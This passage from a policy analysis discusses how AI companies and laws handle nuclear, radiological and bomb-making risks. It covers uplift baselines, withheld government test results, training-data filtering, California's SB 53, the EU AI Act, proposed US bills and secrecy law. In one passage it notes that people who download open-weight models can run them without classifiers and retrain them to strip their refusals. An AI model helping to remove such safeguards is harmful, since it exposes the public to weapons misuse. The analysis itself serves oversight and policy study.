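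Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, keeps the measured uplift from shrinking just because rival models have improved. Google uses a similar baseline for its thresholds, but when deciding whether to release a model it may consider what other public models can already do. If every company makes that comparison, each can conclude that its own model is harmless. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 10% without AI and 30% with any one of five similar models. Removing one model would leave the chance at 30%, because the attacker could use another, even though the five together have tripled the risk.

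Anthropic has noticed this problem. If its case for releasing a model depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, its board must approve the decision. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the company adds little to the total risk. Acknowledging the risk is more honest than relying on the comparison alone, but it doesn't stop the release.

### What outsiders cannot check

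Nuclear-risk tests of AI models differ from most other safety tests because the company that makes the model may not see the full results. The system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, says that Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave the company only general measurements and advice.

Anthropic may remove information from its public risk reports to comply with national security rules, but since July 2026 it has had to disclose each removal. External reviewers can see most of what is withheld from the public, but not material that the law forbids the company to share, which presumably includes any classified nuclear findings. The company must commission a full external review when it has withheld important information about a model capable of automating AI research. Otherwise it must arrange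 a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, and that review can be private.

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's new lower level but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable's extra safeguards block tasks in high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", while a few trusted partners can use Mythos without the relevant safeguards. The card's summary does not mention nuclear weapons. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to see how much outsiders can verify. The reviewers did not test the models.

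Even a researcher with full access to a model would struggle to judge its answers on nuclear risks without a security clearance. The Frontier Model Forum also says that companies find it hard to set meaningful thresholds without realistic information about threats. It hopes to develop shared tests that use no classified information. These could cover site security and acquisition planning, but probably not the details of weapons design.

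The government could still publish much more without revealing sensitive information, including how many people took part in a test, how long they spent and whether newer models did better than older ones. Most usefully, it could say whether the testers compared the model with a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, focus on this comparison, asking whether a model makes non-experts materially better at planning an attack than public tools alone. Without such details, a statement that a model passed its nuclear tests deserves only limited trust.

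### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the model stays on the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's classifier, and no company can read the conversations or close the account. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Google cites this danger as a reason to protect its model files from theft, but its framework also allows it to release them if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

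A company could instead try to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by training several models from scratch, some of them on data with text related to biological threats removed. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the material far better than models protected by earlier methods, even after further training on some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed.

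But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt or let them search for it. Filtering therefore offers less protection against a person who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results may not apply to the largest models.

Anthropic tried a similar approach in 2025, filtering out material on all four types of CBRN weapons. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, with little effect on its other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls filtering promising but says its effectiveness is an open question.

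Filtering may be harder for nuclear weapons than for biology. A company can't compile a full list of what to remove if the list is secret. Much of the relevant physics is also in ordinary textbooks, and a model that has learned it might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is also difficult for home-made bombs, because removing all chemistry related to explosives would make a model less useful to students, miners and firefighters. Filtering seems most likely to help with detailed instructions, which few legitimate users need.

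Even effective filtering protects the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, which is hard to enforce. A company cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas it can fix a faulty classifier the next day.

### The law in December 2026

The laws now in force mostly require companies to examine the risks and explain what they are doing about them. They leave companies considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

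California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

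The act's definition of a catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not list conventional explosives, and it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". This exception protects companies from blame for repeating an encyclopedia. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the exception could also cover a model that gathers scattered facts into a usable plan, which may be most of what AI adds to bomb-making.

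The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess CBRN risks, among others, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They must also look for other serious risks to public safety, which could include conventional explosives. The act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

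The European rules also cover open-weight models if they are capable enough to pose what the act calls systemic risks. That closes a loophole, but regulators still can't monitor a model running on a private computer.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models take unintended actions that harm other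 people.

Resident evaluators with the right clearances could help with nuclear risks, because they could see both the secret tests and the company's systems. The Commerce Department would probably still need the Energy Department's experts to judge the models' answers. The liability rule looks less useful here, because a bomber who gets a chatbot to help has misused it deliberately, which is different from a model acting in a way nobody intended.

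### Could secrecy law cover a model's answer?

An older federal law might apply to AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the “born secret” doctrine could cover weapons information that a model works out from public sources, just as it covers what a person works out. If a chatbot gave someone instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer might be illegally communicating restricted data.

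They think the consequences would differ for open-weight models. A company can filter the answers of a model that runs on its own computers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. If anyone can extract the information from a model's files, the files themselves might be secret, and the government could then ask a court to block their release, as it did with *The Progressive*'s article in 1979.

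The law punishes people only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. An AI company would say that neither was true of it. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the 1979 case, once convinced that the article could do harm, seemed to assume the magazine had reason to believe this. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might become dangerous, and a prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence that they knew of the danger.

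Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold a company liable, even if its model had used only public sources. That seems too confident, since the 1979 case never reached a higher court. In a new case, the government would again risk confirming that the information was correct.

Using companies' warnings against them would also discourage testing and disclosure, because a company that tested its model for nuclear knowledge and published its concerns would be in more legal danger than one that never tested. Zhang and Henderson partly address this by recommending clear thresholds and a process for smaller developers to get their models tested, since private conversations with officials may suit only a few large companies.

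The doctrine could also limit state laws. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state authority over nuclear information, so the Act might override a state law that made companies liable for what their models reveal. California's legislature passed a bill of that kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 seems less likely to be overridden because it mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, and does not make them liable for their models' answers.

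Even Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets. They suggest governments may need to focus on later steps, which for nuclear weapons would presumably include guarding fissile material. The law would also do little about a foreign model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

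Secrecy law does not cover home-made bombs. Prosecutors would have to rely on the 1999 law on bomb-making instructions, which is of little use against a company that doesn't know what its users are planning. With better monitoring, a company would find it much harder to claim ignorance if its classifier flagged someone planning an attack, staff confirmed the alarm and the chatbot kept answering.
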